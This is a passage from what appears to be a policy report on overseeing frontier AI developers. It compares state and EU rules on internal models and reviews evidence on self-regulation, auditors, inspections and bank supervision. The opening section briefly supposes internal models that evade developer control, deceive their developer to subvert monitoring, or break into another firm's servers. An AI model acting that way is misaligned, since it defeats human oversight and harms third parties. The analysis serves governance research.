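Developers use new models for their own research and programming before they sell them, and some models never go on sale. A model that can evade its developer's control is dangerous from the first day of internal use, but most legal duties start later.

In all three states, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the statutes define as making it available to a third party. Giving the model to an outside evaluator for testing does not count as deployment. For internal use, the developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it reviews safeguards before using a model extensively. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. If the framework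 provides for few assessments, the state will receive few summaries. In California, the developer can substitute another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. New York and Illinois require the state agency to agree to the new schedule, so an official can refuse it.

The duty to report incidents covers internal models, but the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is a *critical safety incident* only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, is intended to subvert controls or monitoring, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an internal model broke into another firm's servers and did a few million dollars of damage but hurt nobody, its developer would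 probably have nothing to report unless the deception clause applied. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, but with so few developers, these will reveal little about any one of them.

European law is less clear on internal use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks that arise during development and to notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model. The Office may therefore learn of a model well before its release, but it is doubtful whether it could demand access to one that the company never intends to release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already contest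 the Act's reach over the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Until the Commission or a court settles how far the Act reaches before release, decisions about purely internal models will rest mostly with the developers' staff.

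## When theory says delegated enforcement works or fails

An influential early argument for leaving most of the checking to companies came from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, who thought that companies broke the law far too often. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), he argued that governments could not afford enough inspectors and never would. He proposed that the state require companies to do the inspecting, and that it prosecute those that undermined it.

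### What insiders can see

Braithwaite drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives. An American drug company's head office sent three inspectors unannounced to an Australian plant twice a year, and they stayed for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. An executive at an American firm told him that employees had instructions to answer only the questions FDA inspectors asked, whereas the firm's own inspectors could ask anyone anything.

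Company inspectors could also use methods that the state could not. One quality manager suspected that laboratory staff would dismiss a low reading as an error and record the sample as full strength. He slipped weak samples into their work to see whether they would report them, which a government inspector had no legal authority to do. These stories come from executives describing their own companies, and Braithwaite found such inspection teams mainly at the more reputable firms, so a typical internal enforcer may do far less than these examples suggest.

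Companies that can police themselves may not want to. Braithwaite proposed *enforced self-regulation* to address this. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances, and a public agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. Breaking an approved rule is an offence. An internal compliance group enforces the rules, and if managers overrule it, its director must tell the agency or face prosecution. State inspectors mainly audit the compliance group, but also do a few spot checks of their own. California's SB 53 has companies write their own rules and sets a penalty for breaking them, but it doesn't require the state to approve the rules or anyone to report when managers overrule the compliance group.

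A rule for one company can be short and exact, while a rule for a whole economy tends to be vague or very long. The company can also change its rule quickly when it finds a better method, without setting a precedent for everyone else. American coal mines already worked partly this way. Operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof, and the government approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner, one mine official went to jail for 60 days for having ignored a plan.

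Braithwaite conceded that company lawyers would study a draft rule more closely than any official would, and would slip in provisions whose effect the agency would miss. He had no real answer, except that lawyers exploit complicated general laws too. He also wanted to keep ordinary inspection for firms too small to support an independent compliance group.

### When nobody can specify the outcome

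Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that rules prescribing a technology suit industries in which firms are alike and methods change slowly, while rules requiring a level of performance suit harms that the state can measure cheaply. Where firms differ and the harm is hard to measure, neither kind of rule works, but the state can require each firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them. Coglianese and Lazer call this *management-based regulation*.

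Food safety is an example of delegated enforcement. An inspector cannot see or smell most bacteria, and some food must leave the factory before the laboratory results come back. Regulators therefore require each processor to identify the points at which contamination could enter or survive, set a limit for each point, monitor it and correct any deviation. This approach suits frontier AI at least as well, since AI methods change quickly and nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe.

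Coglianese and Lazer also analyse whether a firm will plan honestly. Sometimes planning uncovers measures that save the firm money, and then the state need only require the plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals follows this reasoning: it requires firms to look for ways to use less, but not to adopt them. More often the measures cost the firm more than it gains, so the state must enforce both the plan and its execution.

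If a regulator forces a firm to adopt the measures it discovers, the firm has a reason not to look for them. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm that looks has a 10 percent chance of discovering a measure that saves it $1 million. It has another 10 percent chance of discovering one that benefits only the public, and the regulator will then force it to adopt that measure at a cost of $2 million. Looking has an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm prefers not to. An AI developer faces the same incentive if a thorough test might reveal a danger that its framework obliges it to fix before release.

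The conditions that justify management-based regulation also make it hard to enforce, because an official who cannot specify a safe product will struggle to recognise a good plan for making one. Coglianese and Nash later concluded, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, that such strategies can help but are unlikely to work well or reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

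### The enforcement pyramid

Whether delegation works also depends on what the state does when a company fails to police itself. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) recommend an *enforcement pyramid*. Most cases end at the base, where the inspector tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it. The regulator starts out cooperative, gets tougher if the company cheats and relents when the company corrects the fault.

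The intermediate steps matter because a single drastic penalty is hard to use. A regulator whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows that. If a regulator has only small penalties, companies can treat them as a cost of business. Ayres and Braithwaite add a second pyramid for whole industries, which runs from self-regulation through enforced self-regulation to detailed state rules with automatic punishment. This gives companies a reason to make self-regulation work, provided they believe the state would really take it away.

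An inspector can also strengthen the internal enforcer. Braithwaite watched mine safety directors take inspectors aside and explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair but would pay if the inspector insisted. Staff told friendly inspectors more than they told hostile ones, but staff would have had less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone.

Friendly relations between inspectors and companies can also turn into capture. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is *tripartism*, which gives citizens' associations a role in enforcement alongside the agency and the company. A trade union, for instance, might monitor workplace safety. Ayres and Braithwaite don't regard all capture as harmful, and argue that outside groups can prevent the harmful kinds while preserving useful cooperation. In AI, an outside group could do little with a redacted framework and a yearly summary,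 so tripartism would require much wider access than current American law gives.

### Compliance for show

The sharpest criticism of delegation is about how companies respond when the law rewards them for having an internal enforcer. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) examined American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines then in force, a court multiplied a convicted company's base fine by a number between 0.05 and 4, and an effective programme could cut the fine by up to 60 percent.

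The guidelines described a compliance programme by its visible parts, including a written code, training, monitoring, a way to report violations and a senior person in charge. A company can buy all of these without changing its conduct, and a judge will find it hard to tell after a violation whether it did so. Krawiec expects companies that profit from breaking the law to continue with smaller penalties, and honest companies to buy expensive programmes because they fear being caught without one. She found little evidence that the programmes reduced misconduct.

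Vague law makes this worse, because somebody has to decide what "effective" means in practice. Much of that work falls to the companies, lawyers, consultants and compliance staff, who all gain from a definition that is easy to satisfy and requires a lot of professional help. SB 53 does not offer lighter penalties to developers that have a compliance department. But California's newer SB 813, which lets a developer use a recognised audit as evidence of care in court, creates an incentive much like the one Krawiec criticises.

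A company may also keep a sincere internal enforcer weak. Braithwaite, who favoured delegation, noted that a company can do this by cutting the enforcer's budget, refusing travel, assigning a bad office or reshuffling the staff. He wanted compliance staff to be hired, paid and promoted by other compliance staff, and their director to report to the chief executive or a committee of the board. In some drug companies only the president could overrule the quality director, and only in writing. Braithwaite thought presidents would rarely do so, because one batch matters little to them and a poisoned customer could end their career. That reasoning is weaker for a frontier developer. Its next model may be its main product for the year, so the chief executive has a strong interest in a release that the safety staff want to delay.

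### Capture of the state's own inspectors

An official who replaces the employee can also be captured. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries typically acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. Firms organise and offer politicians money and votes because each firm gains or loses a great deal from a rule, while each member of the public loses too little to pay attention.

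Stigler wrote mostly about licences, price controls and barriers to new competitors, which established firms often want, but few firms want safety inspectors. Capture of an inspectorate is therefore more likely to mean small budgets, gentle enforcement or requirements that only the largest companies can afford, and it need not involve bribery. Coglianese and Lazer point out that vague management rules make it easier for a captured inspector to interpret every ambiguity in the firm's favour.

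A company can quickly dismiss its safety chief but cannot dismiss a state inspector. It can still offer inspectors their next job or lobby the legislature to shrink the inspectorate, though lobbying is slower and more public than a dismissal. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture gives some reason to expect capture in AI, where a handful of companies have enormous stakes in a few rules.

### When breaking a rule pays

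Economists usually analyse deterrence with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968 and that Coglianese and Lazer adapt. A company obeys a rule when the chance of punishment, times the penalty, exceeds what it gains from the breach:

**p × F > G**

Here *p* is the chance that the state catches and punishes the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. The chance of punishment is itself a product of three chances:

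**p = d × r × q**

A breach is punished only if the enforcer detects it (with probability *d*), the enforcer reports it to someone who can punish it (*r*), and that person imposes the penalty (*q*). The chance of punishment is the product of the three, so if any one is very low, punishment is unlikely even when the other two are high.

Drift mainly lowers detection. People who have seen the same fault many times stop regarding it as a fault, or they make a test easier without noticing that it now misses faults. Capture mainly lowers reporting, since a captured enforcer recognises the breach and keeps quiet. There are exceptions, since a company can deliberately lower detection by understaffing its safety team, and a captured state agency may receive a report and impose no penalty. But the distinction matters for the remedy, because independence does little if enforcers have stopped noticing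 faults, and training does little if they are afraid to report them.

Suppose a company commits 100 breaches, each worth $1 million to it (all numbers here are invented). Its skilled internal enforcer detects 80 but reports only 8 to the state. A less skilled state inspector who examines the systems directly detects 30 and reports them all. The state penalizes half of the breaches reported to it, at $10 million each.

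| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Breaches reported, out of 100 | Expected penalty per breach | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal enforcer alone | 8 | $0.40 million | Yes |
| Inspector alone | 30 | $1.50 million | No |
| Both, working independently | 35.6 | $1.78 million | No |
| Both, but the inspector reads only incomplete company records | 17.6 | $0.88 million | Yes |
| Both, and the enforcer now reports half of what it detects | 58 | $2.90 million | No |

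The inspector deters the company despite being less skilled than the enforcer, who does not deter it. When the two work independently, the inspector also detects 30 percent of the 92 breaches that the enforcer never reported, or 27.6. Adding these to the 8 that the enforcer did report brings the total to 35.6.

Suppose instead that the inspector has no access to the systems and reads the company's files. The enforcer recorded only 40 of the 80 breaches it detected, including the 8 it reported, so the inspector can find only the other 32. It cannot find the 40 that the enforcer left out of the files or the 20 that the enforcer missed. At the same 30 percent rate, the inspector finds 9.6 of the 32. The total, including the 8 reported, falls to 17.6, and the company again gains by committing the breach, even though it has both an internal enforcer and a state inspector.

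Good records could reverse this result. If the enforcer wrote down all 80 breaches so clearly that the inspector found 60 percent of the unreported ones, the total would be 51.2, more than independent inspection achieves. But a company that expects inspectors to read its files has a reason to record less. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may leave out the hazards that only an insider would spot. Braithwaite's compromise was to keep the compliance group's routine reports confidential as long as managers followed its advice.

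The last row of the table shows the effect he hoped for. If regular audits and the threat of prosecution lead the enforcer to report 40 breaches instead of 8, the total rises to 58. In this example, inspection brings more breaches to light by getting the internal enforcer to report them than by finding them directly.

### A small fine against an early release

None of this helps if the penalty is far too small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer can release a model a month early by skipping a test it promised in its framework, and earn an extra $100 million in profit. A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, equals about seven hours of that profit, so even certain punishment would not deter the company. With the 17.8 percent chance of punishment that the two independent enforcers achieve in the table, the penalty would have to exceed $560 million. For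 a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum of $300 million would be enough only if the chance of punishment were above one in three.

The fine is rarely the whole penalty. Allied Chemical made about $600,000 a year from Kepone, an insecticide, and its illegal discharges into the James River cost it almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary restitution. By the formula, the company should never have taken the risk. But according to Braithwaite, the chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. The model assumes that the person making the decision knows the risk, and in a large company bad news often doesn't reach senior management.

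The power to block a release can prevent improper releases even when fines are too small to deter the developer. If an internal enforcer stops four out of five improper releases, a developer facing a $1 million fine still has an incentive to attempt them, but most attempts fail. When penalties are low, a veto may therefore protect the public better than a duty to report, as long as the enforcer dares to use it.

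### Wills's case for supervision

Bank supervision offers a way around some of these problems. Wills's essay for the research organisation GovAI, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as wide access to information combined with discretion to act on it. By law, a company could train a model using more than a threshold amount of computing power only if it submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees at any level, observe meetings and ask for more data, without first suspecting a violation.

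At first, supervisors might only spread good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. Wills argues that this suits a field in which the worst risks are still speculative, because the state can build expertise and an early warning system without setting detailed rules too soon. Supervisors would also learn about models that developers use internally, which current law barely covers.

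In the deterrence formula, supervision raises the probability of detection because inspectors depend less on records the company has prepared. It also allows sanctions that cost the company far more than a $1 million fine, since a month's delay takes away what the company hoped to gain.

Wills acknowledges several drawbacks. Supervisors may defer to companies that know more and pay far better. They may act arbitrarily, obstruct useful innovation or expand into areas that other regulators handle better. Companies may not know what they must do to comply, and a government office holding developers' secrets would attract hackers. Wills considers these problems manageable with careful design and good recruits, and suggests that public service and real authority will attract some experts despite the lower pay.

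Discretion is the hardest of these to manage because it makes capture difficult to see. Outsiders can point to a written rule when a developer breaks it and the state does nothing, but they may never learn about a concern if a supervisor decides after a private meeting that it does not justify a delay. Supervision may therefore uncover more problems while making it harder to tell whether officials act on them.

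### Five predictions

Evidence from older fields can test these theories. If they are right, researchers should find the following.

1. **Checkers report more breaches when the organisation they check no longer chooses and pays them.** This should happen even if their skills and methods stay the same. If reports do not change, financial dependence matters less than the critics of delegation believe.
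2. **When an internal enforcer fails badly, someone inside usually knew.** Investigators should find warnings in the files or in staff testimony that never reached anyone with the power to act. If in most cases nobody had noticed, the main weakness is detection, and more independence would not cure it.
3. **Inspectors who test things themselves find serious faults that inspectors who mainly read company documents miss.** If the two find about the same faults, companies' records are more honest than Coglianese and Lazer fear.
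4. **A newcomer finds faults that a long-serving inspector or committee has stopped recording.** If fresh and familiar enforcers judge the same site or case alike, drift is a smaller problem than the theory suggests.
5. **More frequent inspection changes conduct little where the penalty is much smaller than the gain.** It should change conduct more where inspectors can stop the activity. If companies improve even under trivial penalties, then reputation, habit or conscience matters more than the formula allows.

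## Randomised experiments with inspectors and auditors

Ordinary inspection records are a poor test of these predictions because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, inspected half the plants in one study less than once a year, but might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Comparing the two groups could suggest that inspections make plants dirtier. A before-and-after comparison can instead make inspections look more effective than they are. If a safety agency inspects the factories that had the most injuries last year, some of them will have just had an unlucky year, and their injuries will fall whether or not anyone visits.

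Random assignment removes both errors. When a lottery decides which sites get an inspector, the chosen and unchosen groups start out alike except for chance differences. If they later differ by more than chance would likely produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the inspection. The experiments described here test who should choose and pay an outside auditor, how far officials can rely on a company's own report, and whether more inspections help. None of them gave some firms an internal enforcer with a veto and left others without one.

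### Auditors whom the plant chose and paid

Gujarat's High Court set up an audit scheme in 1996 because state inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit. Most plants in the later experiment had to hire a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Board recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

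Few of the people involved trusted the results. The Board gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought they were inaccurate, and industry asked the court to abolish the scheme because the Board did not follow up on them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives the low price of audits as another reason for doubt. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

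Working with the Board, the researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and put them under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

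The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table gives approximate shares for eight air and water pollutants, calculated from the researchers' estimates. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

| Share of readings | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed audits |
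|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 10% | 9% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors overstated the share of legal readings by 29 percentage points. The reform cut the overstatement to about 5 points.

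For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors hired by the plants reported 93 percent of readings as within the limit and 73 percent as just below it. Repeat measurements found only 19 percent of plants in that narrow range and 59 percent over the limit, a difference that can't be explained by plants spending only enough on filters to pass. The repeat measurements also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, and auditors who only wanted to protect dirty clients would have had no reason to hide clean ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to take and document a proper sample. In terms of the deterrence formula, both detection and reporting had failed.

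The reform did not work by attracting more honest auditors. Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked for both groups of plants at the same time. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at plants under the new rules than at the other plants.

It is less clear which part of the reform caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced the parts together. They doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still make up the readings. Random assignment alone would not have covered the cost of measuring. Some non-random evidence supports two of the parts, accuracy pay and repeat measurements. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when accuracy pay began. After one of an auditor's clients had received an unexpected repeat measurement, the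 auditor also became more accurate at plants that hired it directly, which suggests that auditors had begun to fear being caught there too. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that checkers report more breaches once the organisation they check no longer chooses and pays them, but it does not show that independence would be enough if nobody verified their work.

### What happened to the pollution

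About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

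The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the Board applied its penalties. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. A moderately dirty plant therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor was honest.

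The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that kept their own auditors. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. Better auditors also could not solve the problem of missing reports. Around 30 percent of plants filed none in a given year, and the results suggest that, among plants still choosing their own auditors, especially dirty ones were less likely to file.

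### A company's answers and an official's

A Norwegian experiment directly compared self-reporting with inspection. In 2007 the Norwegian environmental agency began enforcing rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. It had a list of about 2,000 importers and enough staff to visit around 50 a year, so it used a lottery. Officials visited some firms and filled in a form on the premises. Other firms received the same form by post and filled it in themselves. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) analysed 534 of these audits, 420 of them self-audits.

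Officials found at least one violation in 54 percent of the firms they visited, while the self-audits revealed violations in only 30 percent of firms. The lottery should have made the two groups about equally law-abiding, so the self-audits missed more than two fifths of the violators that a visit would have found. Firms may have missed violations without lying, because an importer may not know what its toys contain or what the rules require. The agency also did not record how serious each violation was, so the self-audits may have missed mostly minor ones.

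Self-audits still reduced violations. The agency re-audited a random selection of firms the following year and found violations in 26 percent of them, compared with 41 percent of firms that had not been audited the year before. The reduction was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. Some firms may have learned about rules they had never read by filling in the form. A state that relies on self-reports can improve conduct somewhat while remaining badly informed about how many companies break the rules.

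### When more inspections do little

Telle also tested whether the threat of inspection is enough to make firms comply. Before the first audits, the agency sent a random group of importers a letter saying that it would audit more firms and reminding them that it could report serious violations to the police. A few months later, officials found violations in 41 percent of the audited firms that had received the letter and 33 percent of those that had not. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the letter reduced violations.

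Telle's explanation is that the agency normally responds to a first violation with a warning and a deadline, so a firm can wait until an official catches it and then comply. The letter may have raised the chance of detection, but the chance of a penalty for a first offence remained close to zero. This is a problem for Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which starts with persuasion. Persuasion can correct the firms that inspectors reach, as the large improvement after a visit suggests, but it gives other firms little reason to act. The letter is weaker evidence than the visits because some firms may not have read or believed it.

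The economists who reformed Gujarat's audits also ran an experiment with the Board's own inspectors around the same time. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants and required the Board to assign the additional visits at random too. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers argue that the main reason was which plants the inspectors visited. The Board had previously concentrated its visits on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators. Since the Board kept its harshest penalties for those violators, many of the extra visits could lead to little more than a letter or a citation. Using a model fitted to the experimental data, the researchers estimated that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the Board chose the plants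 as when the same number were assigned at random.

This supports letting inspectors use their judgement. The agency used its discretion to seek out the worst polluters, whereas a captured agency might have left them alone. It could still have favoured particular plants, since the experiment measured its overall pattern. The researchers also found that the Board had poor information about pollution, so inspectors often had to guess, but their discretion was still valuable. Better monitoring, the researchers found, would reduce emissions.

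### Safety inspections and better targeting

Workplace inspections have produced clearer gains. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it had not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no discernible harm to employment, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

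The same researchers later studied a much larger federal lottery, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with injury rates two to four times the national average. The main analysis, publicly registered in advance, covered 13,251 workplaces. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, being chosen for inspection led to 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, measured over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

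Yet Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate from the same programme that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. Part of the gap between this and the 3 percent figure probably exists because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces chosen, and within three years it inspected 24 percent of those not chosen, which made the two groups more alike. The 3 percent figure is not corrected for this, so it probably understates the effect of an inspection. But the researchers fixed that analysis in advance, so it is harder to dismiss as a favourable choice of method. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, though the size of the benefit is less certain than the 9 percent estimates suggest.

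Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to find the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have done nearly as well. As in Gujarat, targeting makes inspections more useful. But both findings came from random visits, and a regulator that never makes any will have trouble learning which violators its targeting misses.

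### How far the results apply to AI developers

Nobody could repeat these experiments on frontier developers. If each of five companies had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and inspection halved it (both numbers are invented), the industry would go from an average of one accident every 20 years to one every 40. Researchers would need centuries of data to detect the improvement. Any useful trial would have to measure something more common, such as whether repeating a test gives the reported result.

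An outside body could check a developer's reported safety results much as the engineering colleges checked audits in Gujarat. After the company or its auditor has reported the results, the outside body could pick a random share of the tests and rerun them on the same model. This would expose invented or selectively reported results, but it would not show whether the tests measure danger. Everyone in Gujarat could agree on how to define a milligram of dust, whereas a model can pass an honestly run test that misses its most dangerous ability.

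There are so few frontier developers that a state can inspect all of them, so the evidence on targeting applies within a company rather than between companies. Inspectors have limited time at each developer and must choose which models, test logs and release decisions to examine. The Gujarat and OSHA results favour letting inspectors follow their suspicions for most of that time, with some records chosen at random so that staff cannot predict what an inspector will read.

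The finding about who picks and pays the auditor probably transfers best to frontier AI, because the conflict of interest is the same. Illinois will have developers choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat had its plants do, and in Gujarat certification and compulsory rotation did not prevent widespread false reporting. Gujarat's auditors sold a cheap, routine service to hundreds of plants, whereas a frontier AI auditor may have a reputation worth protecting. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better in concentrated audit markets, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without oversight. An auditor with only four or five possible clients also has more to lose by offending one of them.

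A state that assigned AI auditors itself could not copy the Gujarat design exactly. Learning how a developer trains and tests its models takes time, and a new auditor each year would have to start over. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work. The state would also need enough qualified auditors to choose among. The Gujarat experiment drew on dozens of certified firms.

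Even honest auditors might not change what developers do. In Gujarat, truthful reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that risked losing their electricity. For a frontier developer, the fines in Illinois are closer in severity to the letters that the Board sent to moderately dirty plants than to a loss of electricity. Unless publishing a bad audit drives away customers or investors, changing how auditors are paid may give the public a more accurate account of a developer's safety practices without improving them.

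## Natural experiments and comparisons in banking

Sometimes an outside event changes oversight for some banks and not for others, and economists can treat it as a *natural experiment*, since no regulator would withdraw inspectors from randomly chosen banks to study the effect. They measure how much each group's conduct changed and subtract one change from the other. If risky lending rose by 6 percentage points at the banks that lost oversight and by 2 points at the rest, the estimated effect is 4 points. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Random assignment would make that likely, but without it researchers have to argue for it and rule out other explanations.

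### A district that lost its supervisors

In September 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations, or *thrifts*, in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and the move was unrelated to the condition of the thrifts. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate. The only two field supervisors who stayed had to cover almost 500 thrifts between them. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, used the move to study how thrifts behave when they have very little supervision.

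The rules stayed the same, and each thrift still had its own managers and directors. A separate group of federal examiners, who mostly checked the books for technical compliance, lost fewer people. Even so, the number of examinations in the district fell by 28 percent, and many were cut from several days to part of a day.

Congress had recently allowed thrifts to move beyond home loans into riskier property lending. In a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that thrifts in the district raised the share of their assets in such investments by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere. By the end of 1985 the gap exceeded 7 points. The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly as a share of assets, which would have made them look safer to an official who read only the headline figures. But the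 rise came entirely from greater use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, the share fell by about 1 percentage point.

Two comparisons suggest that the change was not caused by the fall in oil prices during the period, although oil dominated parts of the district. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the district, which faced the same local economy under a different supervisor, showed no such change.

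In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort. These staff had no previous knowledge of the thrifts, yet the growth in risky lending stopped when they arrived. Enforcement actions rose by 76 percent over the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. This fits the prediction that newcomers find faults that familiar enforcers miss, though in this case there were also far more newcomers than familiar enforcers.

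Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This is a rough extrapolation from how risky assets affected failure elsewhere. They also find that failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have fallen below the capital minimum a year before they failed. Supervisors had let these thrifts keep operating while their losses grew.

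The study is strong evidence that internal management did not make up for the missing supervisors. But these firms lost almost all supervision, and they were weak firms with new freedoms and insured deposits, so the study can't show how much harm a 10 or 20 percent cut in supervisory staff would do.

### More attention for similar banks

A second study looks at smaller differences in supervision. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies of banks through 12 regional Reserve Banks, whose districts date from 1913. The geography of banking has since changed, so a bank of ordinary size in one district may be among the largest in another. In 2014 the biggest banking company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the biggest in the St Louis district had $26 billion.

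*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that supervisors concentrate on roughly the five largest banking companies in their own district. These companies received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. The study matched them with similar companies that ranked lower in other districts. Bad loans made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of lending at the closely watched companies, and their earnings were steadier, but their growth and profits were not significantly lower.

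Most of the difference that extra supervision makes appears in recessions, according to Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020), so a study covering only good years could conclude that the supervision achieved nothing. Shareholders may benefit too, since Bisetti (2023) found that banks lost market value when the Federal Reserve monitored them less.

Hirtle and colleagues cannot rule out that the top-ranked companies differed in some unmeasured way, such as how much competition they faced. They also cannot tell which of the supervisors' activities helped. They suggest that supervisors may give a bank's own risk managers more influence over its business heads, much as Braithwaite's mine inspectors helped safety directors get repairs paid for. The comparison left out the very largest banks because they had no lower-ranked match, and frontier developers resemble those banks more than the mid-sized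 ones that remained.

### How a lower risk estimate saves capital

A bank funds most of its lending with deposits and other borrowed money. The rest is capital, which comes mainly from shareholders and takes the first losses. Banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators do, because the same profit then goes to a smaller investment. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany applied from 2007, the minimum for a loan is:

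**capital = 8% × risk weight × size of the loan**

The agreement lets banks choose between two ways of setting the risk weight. Under the *standard approach*, an unsecured loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100 percent, so a loan of €100 million requires €8 million of capital. Under the *internal approach*, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a weight. With the formula's usual assumptions for a company loan, the results are:

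| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | €4.0 million |

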